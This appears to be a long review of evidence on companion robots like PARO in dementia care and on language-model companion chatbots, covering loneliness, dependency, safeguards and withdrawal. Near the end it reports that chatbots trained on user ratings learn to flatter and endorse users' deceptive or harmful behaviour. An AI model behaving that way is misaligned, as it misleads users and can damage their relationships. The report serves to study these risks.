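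Nobody on a ward may use PARO during an outbreak of infection. This is reasonable, but residents can lose the robot without warning, possibly when they also have fewer visitors. The procedure does not provide for a substitute. A washable soft toy that belongs to one resident would be an obvious choice.

### What to say when a resident asks if it is alive

Carers who use dolls in dementia care generally follow the resident's lead. They offer the doll without saying it is a baby, and call it a baby only if the resident does. Staff can use this rule to decide what to call the doll, but it is less helpful when a resident asks whether the doll is alive.

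The French professionals agreed that staff should introduce a robot openly as a robot, but several warned against repeating this too often. A neuropsychologist thought it would be tiresome and pointless for a clinician to keep interrupting a resident to remind her that the seal was a machine when she was talking to it much as she might to a stuffed animal.

If a resident asks directly about the robot, a carer could say, "It's a robot seal, and it moves when you stroke it." This answers her question and suggests something to do next. If she asks because she thinks the seal is hungry or in pain, the carer can add that it doesn't need food and isn't hurt. Tone matters too. One psychologist in the French study objected to carers telling a resident in a childish voice that she had "a nice toy", because it made the activity seem infantile.

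No study described here has compared answers to see which caused the least distress. Staff can also depart from the advice. In the Canadian study described below, they encouraged residents with phrases such as "He likes you." This goes beyond following a resident's lead, because the carer introduces the idea that the robot has feelings. "He moves when you talk to him" would invite a resident to respond just as well.

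### Workload and cost in a Canadian dementia unit

Ohno, Zeid and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term care residents and staff perspectives on PARO using video-reflexive ethnography (VRE)*, describe how these safeguards look to the staff who would have to maintain them. In February and March 2025, ten residents of a 36-bed dementia unit in British Columbia took part in group sessions with PARO, each about 40 minutes long, twice a week for four weeks. Residents took turns with the robot for 5 to 10 minutes each, and the researchers withdrew it at any sign of discomfort. Afterwards, ten staff members watched five clips, each under 20 seconds long, and discussed whether they could make PARO part of their routine.

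Seven residents regularly engaged with PARO, while three preferred to watch. Staff liked what they saw but attributed much of it to the people who placed the robot within reach, guided residents' hands and talked about what it was doing. They expected that without this help PARO would end up "sitting in the corner of the room."

The time involved explains their caution. Eight 40-minute sessions take up more than five hours of a staff member's time, not counting cleaning and charging. A resident who attended all eight would have had PARO for a total of 40 to 80 minutes. One staff member was present at each session, but she did not run it alone. The research team had ten members, one for every resident in the study.

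The unit's manager wanted something that would engage residents and free staff for other work. PARO engaged residents but did not free staff. It was too heavy or too wide for some residents in wheelchairs, so someone had to hold it steady. Staff also expected residents to try to feed it, as they had with another robotic animal. The manager said that PARO would probably not succeed if it needed constant supervision.

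Staff also counted PARO's price against it. At about US$6,000, one PARO cost as much as about 30 of the dolls and heartbeat-simulating robotic cats they already had. The manager thought residents liked these just as much and concluded that the unit did not really need such an advanced robot. Ohno and colleagues did not test her impression by comparing the objects, but it fits the results of Moyle's trial with the switched-off seal.

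The manager also imagined keeping PARO in a basket, where staff could wipe it and hand it over quickly, whereas RDaSH requires a locked cupboard. A basket would make the robot easier to use when a resident is upset, but also easier to leave with her. Workload also makes the safeguards harder to follow in other ways. A geriatrician told Ware and colleagues about a home that used PARO only at night so that it would not interfere with daytime activities. Homes usually have the fewest staff on duty at night to supervise its use.

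The Canadian staff could not use PARO outside the research sessions, so their comments are predictions about what they would do. Some thought the extra time might be worthwhile if it gave residents company they would not otherwise have. A home needs enough staff to spare that time, and the German Ethics Council (2020) raised the concern that robots might make care work even more intense.

Facilitation, time limits and repeated checks of assent are the safeguards most likely to lapse when researchers leave, because they take staff time at every session. Hung's team saw supervision disappear in this way. Cleaning is more likely to last where a hospital requires a signed record, and sharing will probably continue as long as robots are expensive.

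### Ending use

Plans for withdrawing a robot are the least developed safeguard. The RDaSH procedure covers the end of each session, when staff clean PARO and put it away, but not what to do when a patient moves, the robot breaks or the ward stops using it. Yet the nursing-home resident who had RoBoHoN grew more distressed after she lost it.

A French specialist in cancer care for older people described how she prepares patients to use a robot seal for a short time. Before changing a painful dressing, she tells the patient that the robot is there to hold and to distract from the pain, that it will stay for a while afterwards, and that they will then move on to something else. Patients then know from the start that the robot is temporary, but those who can't remember the explanation would need a familiar routine, such as handing the seal over and going to tea.

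When a device is used long term, Palmier and colleagues recommend in their 2024 review checking regularly whether it still serves the user's interests and reassessing how much she trusts it. This could catch a problem before the robot is removed. The Danish Council also suggested watching how the robot affects the resident's sense of who she is, and whether other people have begun to look down on her for being absorbed in a machine. These checks are only advice, and no one has tested whether homes that follow them have fewer residents in distress after a robot is removed.

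### A resident's first month

Suppose a care home with one PARO is considering using it with Ruth, an 84-year-old resident with moderate dementia who calls out in the late afternoon. Ruth is invented, and the schedule and numbers below are illustrative.

For two weeks before the first session, staff count how often Ruth calls out and note her meals, activities and visitors. She calls out about ten times a week, goes to tea every weekday and sees her daughter twice a week. Her daughter says that Ruth kept dogs and has no history of severe mental illness, and agrees to the trial on Ruth's behalf. The manager names the two carers who will run the sessions and decides what will happen if PARO becomes unavailable. If nobody can supervise, the home should offer a soft toy instead.

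In week 1, a carer cleans her own hands and Ruth's, puts the seal on a table and says, "This is a robot seal. Would you like to stroke it?" Ruth strokes it for ten minutes. The carer then tells her that the seal is going back to its cupboard and walks with her to tea. On Thursday Ruth turns her head away, so the carer removes the seal without trying to persuade her, stays to chat, and records a refusal.

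In week 2, Ruth accepts PARO on both days, but on Thursday she refuses to go to tea because she wants to stay with it. In the Canadian study, a resident called Ashley also chose to stay with PARO instead of going to teatime, which she used to enjoy. The staff member who had invited her saw this as a sign of a strong connection that might help with pain or distress. A refusal like this could also be the first sign that the robot is replacing something the resident used to enjoy, and one afternoon isn't enough to tell which it is. Ruth's carer brings the tea to her and moves the next session to the morning so that she no longer has to choose.

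In week 3, a stomach bug stops shared activities on the unit, and PARO stays in its cupboard. Staff give Ruth a washable toy seal of her own. She asks for "the other one" twice on the first day and then stops asking. This unplanned break shows how she copes without the robot while there is still time to change the plan. If she had called out far more than before the trial, or refused food, the manager would have had good reason not to increase her use of PARO.

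**Week 4 and the review.** Sessions resume. That week, Ruth calls out eight times, goes to tea every day and sees her daughter twice. The carers, the manager and her daughter look at the notes together, then put the seal in front of Ruth and ask what she thinks. The fall from ten to eight means little, because a count of about ten can easily vary by three from week to week. Her visits and activities have not declined, and she smiles when the seal appears.

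The carers have spent about two and a half hours on Ruth's six sessions, including setup and cleaning. They decide to continue twice a week for another month and to offer the toy seal on some afternoons to see whether it works as well. If it does, Ruth can keep it beside her whenever she likes, and the carers can spend the time they save sitting with her.

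## Evidence on language-model companions

Most safeguards for companion robots rely on a carer in the room. People usually talk to a chatbot alone and for as long as they like, so researchers have to learn about its effects from questionnaires, usage records and the conversations themselves. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) includes a survey of 2,028 UK adults. A third said they had turned to AI for company, conversation or emotional support in the previous year, and 4% did so daily. Far more of them had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT for this than companion apps, so trials of ordinary assistants are relevant here too.

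### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Their average age was about 40, and most had never used a companion chatbot. Researchers at MIT ran the trial with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and employed four of the authors.

Participants were randomly assigned to type to the chatbot, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one. They were also randomly assigned to discuss personal prompts (such as what they were most grateful for), non-personal prompts (such as how history had shaped technology) or anything they liked. They rated their loneliness from 1 to 4 and their contact with family and friends from 0 to 5. They also rated their emotional dependence on the chatbot, meaning distress at being separated from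 it and a feeling of needing it, and their problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences.

Over the four weeks, participants became very slightly less lonely and socialized very slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so a holiday or a change of season could explain either result. Few people became very dependent in the first week, when the average score was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

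The differences between the groups were also small. People who spoke to ChatGPT ended up a little less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but also slightly less dependent. One might expect them to be more dependent if intimate conversation caused dependency.

Even these comparisons are less secure because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for how long people used the chatbot. The expressive voice led to longer use, averaging 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Someone who types for ten minutes a day may therefore be keener or lonelier than someone who talks for ten minutes, so after the adjustment, random assignment no longer ensures that the groups are alike.

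The findings on heavy use drew the most concern. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, but individual averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. Those who spent longer with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end, socialized less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. The link was strongest for dependence. The small advantages of voice over text also faded among heavier users.

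In an exploratory analysis, older participants and people who had used companion apps before tended to finish the trial more dependent on the chatbot. The age result deserves a follow-up in elder care, but the sample included few very old people, and the researchers ran many such comparisons.

### Why heavy use within a trial proves little

This trial randomly assigned the voice and the topic, but each participant chose how many minutes to spend beyond the daily task. It can therefore show the causal effects of voice and topic, but its evidence on the effects of that extra time is only observational.

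A participant whose marriage breaks up in the second week might start talking to ChatGPT for 25 minutes every evening and report in the fourth week that she is lonelier than before. The chatbot may have made her lonelier, made no difference or kept her from becoming lonelier still. Adjusting for her loneliness on the first day can't distinguish between these possibilities, because the breakup happened afterwards. The link between heavy use and problematic use is even weaker evidence, because the questionnaire for problematic use asks partly about excessive use, so heavy users are bound to score higher.

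To find out whether using AI more causes loneliness, researchers have to assign how much people use it. In mid-2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to stay off AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

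Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group with the longer break (p = 0.028). That is roughly one point on the 20-to-80 loneliness scale, a third of the benefit that Murayama and Takase found for the robot BOCCO emo. The group also saw more people in person, by 0.18 standard deviations, and felt better supported. According to the abstract, they spent more time socializing. That difference grew over the fortnight, but on average it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.077). Their general wellbeing and emotional state did not change measurably.

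About 8% of participants who commented on their social life said they had turned to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, for example by asking a relative for a recipe. Zhao and colleagues call the loss of such exchanges "displacement". It is closer to social withdrawal, as that term was used for care homes above, because the users themselves stop asking other people.

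The people in the trial who used AI most each day did not gain the most from stopping, which is also a reason to doubt that longer daily use explains the loneliness of Fang's heavy users. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did gain more, so years of habit may matter more than daily minutes. However, participants estimated their own daily use, and all were fairly regular users.

Participants knew which group they were in and may have expected a break from AI to help them. Those who stayed off it for two weeks received a bonus of $80, compared with less than $6 for the one-day group. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%, compared with 14%), but the results were similar when the researchers corrected for dropout.

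How people entered the trial matters more for the question of dependency. Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded anyone who could not face stopping. Most of them (84%) also used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. The trial is good evidence that ordinary AI use can slightly reduce human contact, but it provides little evidence about people whose main confidant is a chatbot.

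### Chatbots compared with people and with word games

Critics of companion robots wanted trials in which one group got the same amount of time with a person. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes such a trial of a chatbot by a Canadian team. The researchers assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: chatting with Sam, an AI designed to be a supportive friend, texting a fellow student they did not know, or writing one sentence in a journal.

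Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than journaling did, although it left students in a less negative mood. Sam's messages also expressed more empathy than the human partners' messages did. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that students who chatted with Sam missed the chance to give support as well as receive it. Students were more likely to reply with care when texting a person.

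This result adds to the doubt about BOCCO emo, since the human operators who wrote its replies may have produced much of the benefit. But students have classmates around them, and Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, said a chatbot might still help more isolated people such as the elderly.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 Americans to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a commercial companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle, which are equally easy to do alone on a phone. The games served much the same purpose as the switched-off seal in Moyle's trial, by giving the control group a daily routine and the same attention from the researchers.

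Among the 155 participants who finished the trial, Replika had no measurable effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. People who chatted with it reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but this difference was gone by the third week. A trial of this size could easily miss an effect as small as the one Zhao's team found.

Four weeks later, 65 people in each group replied to a follow-up. Forty had kept playing word games after the trial, while only 14 had kept using Replika, and six of them were still using it at the follow-up. So most people who start using a companion because a researcher asks them to will drop it without difficulty. We can't infer from this how hard it is to stop for people who sought out a companion because they were lonely.

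Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week experiment in which Chandra and colleagues randomly assigned 149 participants either to use a chatbot for emotional and social conversations for at least ten minutes a day or to carry on as usual. The chatbot users became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and they increasingly said that they liked spending time with other people. Most of the people who borrowed RoBoHoN also seem to have felt attached without becoming dependent.

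### Varying the chatbot's warmth

Kirk and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's behaviour affects how attached people become to it. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a language model whose internal workings researchers can alter. They found a pattern in its internal activity that corresponds to "relationship-seeking" behaviour, such as joking, claiming to have feelings and taking a personal interest in the user. They then made five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm, by adding or subtracting measured amounts of this pattern.

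The 2,028 adults from the survey each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either emotional matters or British politics, and to use the model with or without memory of earlier conversations.

At first, participants found the warmer versions more engaging than the colder ones, by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because the warmer versions had become less engaging and the colder ones more so. PARO's effect on pleasure also shrank by more than half over ten weeks.

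Attachment did not fade in the same way. Every week participants rated how sad they felt when a conversation ended, and those with warmer versions averaged 6 points higher out of 100. Sadness rose in every group over the month, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Sadness was highest with moderately warm versions, and the warmest put some people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment.

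At the end, participants could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. This is a useful check on the questionnaires because saying goodbye took time that participants didn't have to give. But people also often said goodbye to the coldest version of the AI, so politeness may explain many of the farewells.

The finding most likely to be quoted from this study is that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers describe as a sign of dependency forming. On its own, the figure means little. Wanting rose in 68% of participants and liking fell in 41%, so about 28% would have shown both if the two trends were unrelated. Being sadder when chats end while enjoying them less is also far short of dependency.

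The difference between the randomized groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who had a warm version of the chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more went on wanting it while enjoying it less. When the warm version was combined with emotional topics, it was one more for every 11. A company that makes its chatbot warmer can therefore expect somewhat more users to show this pattern.

Using a warmer version for a month had no measurable effect on emotional health or on social health, which included loneliness. People who discussed emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, which would be hard to notice in any one person.

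In two experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants chose whether to tell a person or an AI about an emotional experience, and were then randomly assigned to one or the other for a five-minute text chat. The analysis covered 944 people, who rated the AI's support as better than a person's only if they had asked for the AI. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, whichever they had first chosen.

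Shi and colleagues then looked at Fang's 981 participants and found that their preferences shifted from people towards AI over the 28 days, but only when the conversations were personal. Since people with personal topics also scored slightly lower on dependence in Fang's analysis, a growing preference for AI does not necessarily mean growing dependence. A stated preference also does not show that anyone spoke to their friends less. The experiments do raise a concern for care homes, where residents rarely choose the device. A resident who wanted a visitor and got a chatbot may find it less comforting than the research on willing users suggests.

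| Trial | People randomized | What chance decided | Length | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | Text or voice; topic | 4 weeks | Fell very slightly; no group without a chatbot |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | Replika or word games | 3 weeks | No clear difference |
| UBC | 296 | Chatbot, fellow student or journal | 2 weeks | Fell only with the fellow student |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | Warmth, topic and memory | 4 weeks | No clear effect of warmth on social health |
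| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 14 days or 1 day without AI | 2 weeks | Fell more with the longer break |

### A year with Character.AI

These trials assigned people to a chatbot for at most five weeks, and most participants had not been looking for a companion. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had sought one out. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, and surveyed them again about a year later, when only 439 replied.

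About a quarter of those 439 people had stopped using the app. Those who had used it most intensively at the start were the most likely to have continued, and a year later they tended to use it more for companionship and confide in it more. Among the 331 who had continued, the number who described some form of companionship rose from 173 to 217. This suggests that some people who chat with the app regularly come to form a relationship with it.

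People who were more involved with their chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues read this as a sign that chatbots reduce wellbeing by replacing human contact.

That is hard to establish because the researchers asked about time spent with people only in the second survey, alongside the questions about current chatbot use. Losing touch with friends may lead people to use chatbots, which would produce the same pattern in the data. Heavy involvement at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing a year later once the researchers allowed for later use. The indirect links were also very small, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. With almost two thirds of the original group missing, the people who were helped or harmed most may not have answered.

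Zhao's experiment makes the researchers' explanation more plausible, since participants saw more of each other when they gave up AI. But they had mostly been using AI to get things done. None of these studies has randomly assigned a break to people who use a chatbot mainly for company.

### How a bond forms

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, studied how people come to see a chatbot as a companion. They first surveyed 303 users of companion apps about how capable and humanlike their own chatbot seemed, how much they confided in it and how attached they were to it. Some questions came from addiction research, such as whether the chatbot dominated their thoughts, whether they needed more and more of it, and whether they felt bad without it.

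The researchers then invited 110 of these users to chat once a week for four weeks with a chatbot with no special personality. About three quarters stayed to the end. At first, participants saw the chatbot quite differently from their own companion, but from the third week their impressions of the two began to converge.

This bears on Khan and Blagrove's test of whether a bond is selective. If a generic chatbot can seem like an old companion after three conversations, some users may be attached to a kind of conversation more than to a particular companion, and a replacement might comfort them if they lost theirs. Questionnaires are limited evidence for this, though, because people who answer the same questions every week may settle into giving the same answers. Hwang and colleagues also did not take away anyone's own companion, which is when a preference for it would show.

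### Reliance and overreliance in real conversations

Usage logs record what people do outside of studies. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. Emotional conversations are concentrated among a small number of users. A trial that recruits typical users will therefore include few of the people most at risk, and its average result may look reassuring even if some of them are harmed.

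*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers the clearest definitions of emotional reliance and overreliance on AI. Emotional reliance means turning to an AI for emotional support and for help managing one's feelings, which the researchers do not consider a problem in itself. It becomes overreliance when it is "increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive, or autonomy-reducing." For example, someone might find it hard to end a conversation, leave important decisions to the chatbot, or put it ahead of family and friends. The researchers treat any resulting harm, such as a damaged relationship or growing isolation, as a separate question.

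As used in earlier sections, dependency requires both overreliance and harm. Measuring them separately lets researchers count how often overreliance occurs without harm, instead of treating one as proof of the other.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for both in 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. The donors came from an earlier survey of 303 users, apparently the one Hwang's team ran. The researchers excluded pure role-play conversations, since a user who writes "I can't live without you" as a character may not mean it. Five people then coded the remaining conversations.

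At least one behaviour linked to overreliance appeared in 72 conversations (63.2%), and signs of harm appeared in 12 (10.5%). Even if all 12 were among those 72, five out of six conversations with such behaviour showed no signs of harm.

Neither percentage measures how many chatbot users are dependent. A conversation counted towards the 63.2% if even one message contained such behaviour, and only about one in ten of the users' messages did. Half of the 63 donors whose files had usable dates had histories spanning less than about two and a half hours, too short to show reliance growing. Harm is also easy to miss in a transcript, because a person who has stopped seeing friends may never mention it to the chatbot. People with more to hide are probably less likely to donate their conversations.

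The study is more useful for showing what the worrying conversations had in common. Harm did not follow from any one behaviour, and the researchers looked at how behaviours combined with each other and with the user's circumstances, such as distress, deference to the chatbot's judgement and a lack of other support. Similarly, the nursing-home resident who lost RoBoHoN had no relatives and was already distressed before the robot came.

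The most serious claims concern individual cases. In a lawsuit against the developer of Character.AI, the mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III alleges that he became deeply attached to one of the app's characters and withdrew from other activities before he died by suicide. The allegation does not establish what caused his death, but trials of a few hundred or a few thousand healthy adults could not rule out such rare outcomes.

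### When a chatbot changes or disappears

A company can alter or close a chatbot for all its users at once, whereas a care home can withdraw PARO gradually and offer something else. Examples include changes to Replika, the closure of the companion app Soulmate and OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that some users had grown fond of.

This kind of loss is unusual because the user's phone may look the same afterwards and the chatbot still answers to the same name, whereas a broken RoBoHoN has plainly stopped working. Bertina and Shakeri (2026) explain in *Irresponsible Counselors* that a language model does not itself remember past conversations. A chatbot seems to know its user because the company stores earlier conversations or facts about the user and feeds them back to the model. Replacing the model may therefore change how the chatbot speaks even if the company keeps the stored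 records, while deleting them removes the shared history but may leave its way of speaking unchanged.

Soulmate's users described its closure as the loss of a relationship, according to Nguyen and colleagues, and some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. Kirk and colleagues also cite reports, which they describe as circumstantial, of distress after outages and changes to AI companions. These accounts show that people can be distressed at losing a chatbot as well as a robot. They can't show how common this is, because users who are upset have more reason to describe their feelings than users who aren't.

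Researchers could learn more from such events, because the company's decision has little to do with how any one user is feeling that week. They would need to have measured users' loneliness and mood before the change, which would give them the baseline that Yamazaki's team lacked. They could then compare these users with users of a similar app that stayed the same, and keep measuring for some months.

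The planned withdrawals in trials have been much gentler. Zhao's participants were no worse off emotionally during two weeks without AI, and they were less lonely. Most of the Replika users in Guingrich and Graziano's study stopped using it when the study ended. But Zhao's participants were paid for the break and knew it would last two weeks, and the Replika users had used the app for only three weeks. Someone who has confided in a chatbot every night for two years and learns that it will close in three days is in a very different position.

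### Older people and people with dementia

The people in this research are much younger than care-home residents. Fang's participants were 40 on average, Guingrich and Graziano's were 34, and Nguyen's donors were about 33. In Kirk's survey, the odds of having used AI for company or support fell by about 2% with each year of age, so a 75-year-old had less than half the odds of a 35-year-old. None of the chatbot trials or follow-up studies described above set out to recruit people with dementia.

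Many of the systems built for older people add a language model to an existing robot, such as Pepper or NAO. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026) reviews this work. In most cases the model supplies the conversation while the robot's movements change little, so the robot can talk about almost anything but still does little physically.

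A language model can make a robot easier to use. Blavette and colleagues tested successive versions of a social robot in a geriatric day-care unit. Its acceptability score rose from 15.4 to 22.5 out of 30, and its usability score rose from 47.9 to 69.3 out of 100. The robot also misunderstood people less often after the team added a language model. But the team kept improving the robot between rounds, so the language model may not account for all of these gains.

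A robot that talks can also fail in ways that PARO can't. When Irfan and colleagues had older Swedish adults talk to a robot that ran on GPT-3.5, it interrupted them, answered slowly, repeated itself and gave out-of-date information. GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, and newer ones should make fewer errors in content. Besides getting the content right, though, the robot has to hear a quiet or slurred voice in a noisy room and recognize that a long pause may mean the speaker is looking for a word.

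Of the studies of language-model devices that Qiu and colleagues describe in any detail, only one clearly involved people with dementia. In that study, Lima and colleagues compared a smart speaker, a face on a tablet and a robot. People talked readily to all three, with verbal engagement above 94%. The robot was the hardest to use, because people had to remember a name to get its attention. PARO's physical body makes it easy to approach without instructions, but a body did not help here because users also had to remember the name.

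Another system estimates a person's score on a dementia screening test from everyday conversation, which might help a doctor notice a decline early. But a companion could then be assessing someone who thinks she is only chatting, and a resident who can't remember being told about the assessment has no way of knowing when she is being tested.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that most studies have measured whether people can use the robots, like them and take part in activities, and that there is little evidence yet of lasting changes in health or care. A successful product and a developing dependency would both produce high engagement in the first few weeks. Berlinger's study of the talking companion ElliQ, described earlier, examined the company's documents, so it can't provide the missing evidence either.

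The nearest evidence for older people who live alone comes from other groups. A chatbot relieved the Canadian students' loneliness no more than a journal did, but the students had plenty of people to talk to. A widow who sees her relatives once a month could benefit more, but she would also have less support if the company changed the product. To learn whether the benefit or the risk matters more, researchers could lend a language-model companion to people like those who borrowed RoBoHoN and compare it with a weekly phone call from a volunteer.

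## Which findings and safeguards carry over to language-model companions

Until someone runs that comparison, anyone judging language-model companions for older people has to rely partly on studies of robots. A finding about robots carries over only if whatever produced it also exists in a chatbot. If PARO calms a resident through its weight and fur, for instance, that isn't evidence that an app would calm her. Trials of chatbots are better evidence, but their participants were mostly healthy and much younger.

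### Five robot findings

Companion robots seem to reduce loneliness modestly, mainly when compared with receiving nothing. They may do this by filling an empty afternoon, by being pleasant to touch, or because a visitor comes with them. A chatbot can fill the afternoon, but it usually comes without a visitor or anything to hold. Unlike PARO, it can also answer questions, and Tamir points out that a conversational robot can tolerate the repetition typical of some cognitive impairments, where a human carer may sound irritated. A woman who asks twenty times when her son is coming could get twenty patient answers, though a language model without information about his visit might make up a time.

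The direct evidence on chatbots is less encouraging than the robot trials. Chatbots relieved loneliness no more than word games or a journal did. Hansen and colleagues also report that a group programme with PARO still had an effect on loneliness at a four-month follow-up, whereas the therapy chatbot Fido did not, but this rests on only one trial of each. The caution about benefits therefore carries over to chatbots, but the average effect in robot trials does not predict how well chatbots will work.

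Residents paid more attention to the PARO seal when it was switched on than when it was off, but switching it on did not clearly improve their mood. A response attracts attention because it seems meant for the person who prompted it, and a chatbot's reply is far more specific than a seal's cry. In Kirk's trial, warmer chatbots similarly increased attachment but had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. Affection and time spent are therefore poor measures of benefit for both kinds of machine. Chatbots can't be tested against a switched-off version in the same way, because a switched-off PARO is still soft to stroke, while a chatbot that doesn't respond offers nothing. Researchers can only compare one style of chatbot reply with another, or chatbot use with a different activity.

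In van Maris's study of the robot Pepper, average attachment stayed stable and two of 14 people were strongly attached. This is probably because people differ in how much they want from a companion, and repeated contact lets a few of them form a strong bond. Strong reliance was also unusual in the chatbot studies, but they don't support the finding that attachment stays level. Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the four weeks of Kirk's study, and more of the continuing Character.AI users described companionship after a year. People had only eight short, scripted meetings with Pepper in which to become attached.

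Khan and Blagrove give a reason to expect some people to form stronger bonds with chatbots than with companion robots. Time together is a poor guide to attachment, because the person an infant becomes attached to is not always the one who does most of the routine care. Attachment in their strict sense depends on whom someone turns to when frightened, ill, in pain or exhausted. A chatbot is within reach at night, when PARO may be locked in a cupboard. It therefore has many more chances to become a source of comfort in distress, although no study described here has tested whether it gives people a lasting sense of security.

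Distress at losing a companion should carry over to chatbots, because both of its likely causes exist there too. People can miss a particular companion, as some AIBO owners seem to have done, or miss having company at all, as RoBoHoN's users probably did two months after losing the robot. Hansen and colleagues suggest that even befriending schemes, in which volunteers keep people company, can leave a sense of loss when they end abruptly. Among chatbot users, reactions have varied with how the loss came about. People who gave up AI for a trial mostly coped well, whereas some users of Soulmate reported grief when the company closed it.

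The finding least likely to carry over is that facilitated robot sessions increase conversation among the people present. This effect depends on an object everyone in the room can see and a person who draws others in, and a private chat on a phone has neither. The best evidence on chatbots suggests the opposite, since Zhao's participants saw more people when they stopped using AI.

Research on other digital programmes suggests that taking part with other people matters. Hansen and colleagues reviewed online courses that teach skills such as mindfulness and managing negative thoughts. Among older people, group courses reduced loneliness by 0.43 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.69), while solo courses reduced it by 0.12 (−0.05 to 0.29). Group courses also did better across all ages, even though researchers compared half of them with another activity, a tougher comparison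 than the waiting list or no treatment used for nearly all the solo courses. Chance may explain part of the gap, and the courses did not test companions. But a care home that put a talking device in the lounge and had a carer lead the conversation might get the social benefit that homes have seen with PARO.

### Conditions that differ

| Condition | Companion robot in a care home | Language-model companion | Likely effect on the chatbot's risk |
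|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of use | Staff usually set them | The user sets them | Higher for the heaviest users |
| Speech and memory | PARO only cries; some robots talk | Open-ended talk, often with stored facts about the user | Higher |
| Touch | Fur, weight and movement | Usually none | Unclear |
| Private use | Often shared, with a carer nearby | Usually alone | Higher, because nobody sees a problem develop |
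| Who chose it | A manager, relative or researcher | Usually the user | Mixed: clearer consent, but lonely people may seek it out |
| Commercial incentive | Often a single sale | Continuing payments or advertising | Higher |
| Changes by the supplier | A working PARO stays as it is | The company can alter or close it overnight | More removal distress |

Average use was similar in the two studies, at about 39 minutes a week with PARO for Moyle's residents and about 37 minutes a week with ChatGPT for Fang's participants. Both figures largely reflect how much use the researchers asked for. Maximum use differed because the PARO schedule capped every resident's time, while Fang's heaviest user averaged more than three hours a week and could have gone on for longer.

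Commercial incentives may matter more than hours of use. When a care home buys PARO, the manufacturer earns nothing extra if a resident holds it all day. A chatbot company doesn't always profit from longer conversations either, because each reply costs money to generate, but a customer who can't face leaving keeps paying. *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains how this incentive could affect what a chatbot writes. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, which can teach the models to flatter. The committee cites a Stanford study in which AI endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did, a kind of approval PARO cannot give. A single conversation with a flattering AI made participants less willing to repair a quarrel, yet users came to trust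 and want such systems more.

### Whether robots understate or overstate the risk

The risk of dependency may be greater with language-model companions than with robots, because people tire of robots. PARO has a small repertoire, and residents' pleasure in it soon faded. A language model can find something new to discuss every evening and bring up what the user said last month. Robot trials could also have missed much of any dependency that occurred, so the lack of reports doesn't show that a more engaging product is safe for someone using it alone.

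This argument assumes that conversation stays interesting, but people often lose interest. Kirk's warmer chatbots also lost much of their appeal within a month. The argument is strongest for people who have already made a chatbot their main confidant, because their interest has lasted.

Findings from dementia care may also overstate the risk for healthy adults. A resident with dementia may not understand what the robot is, may be unable to switch it off or leave the room, and may have nobody else to talk to. Most healthy adults know they are using software, can close it, and have work, friends or family to return to. But dementia can also shorten grief. One RoBoHoN user seems to have forgotten the robot after a day, whereas a healthy user can keep grieving while rereading two years of messages.

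These arguments apply to different people, so averaging them would be a mistake. For example, a family might give a talking companion to a widow with early dementia. She has the vulnerabilities of a care-home resident but no staff to look after her, and the product has the features that make chatbots more absorbing than robots. Researchers have studied people like her least. Her family would be wiser to treat her as a high-risk user than to rely on reassuring results from healthy adults.

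### Counterparts to the care safeguards

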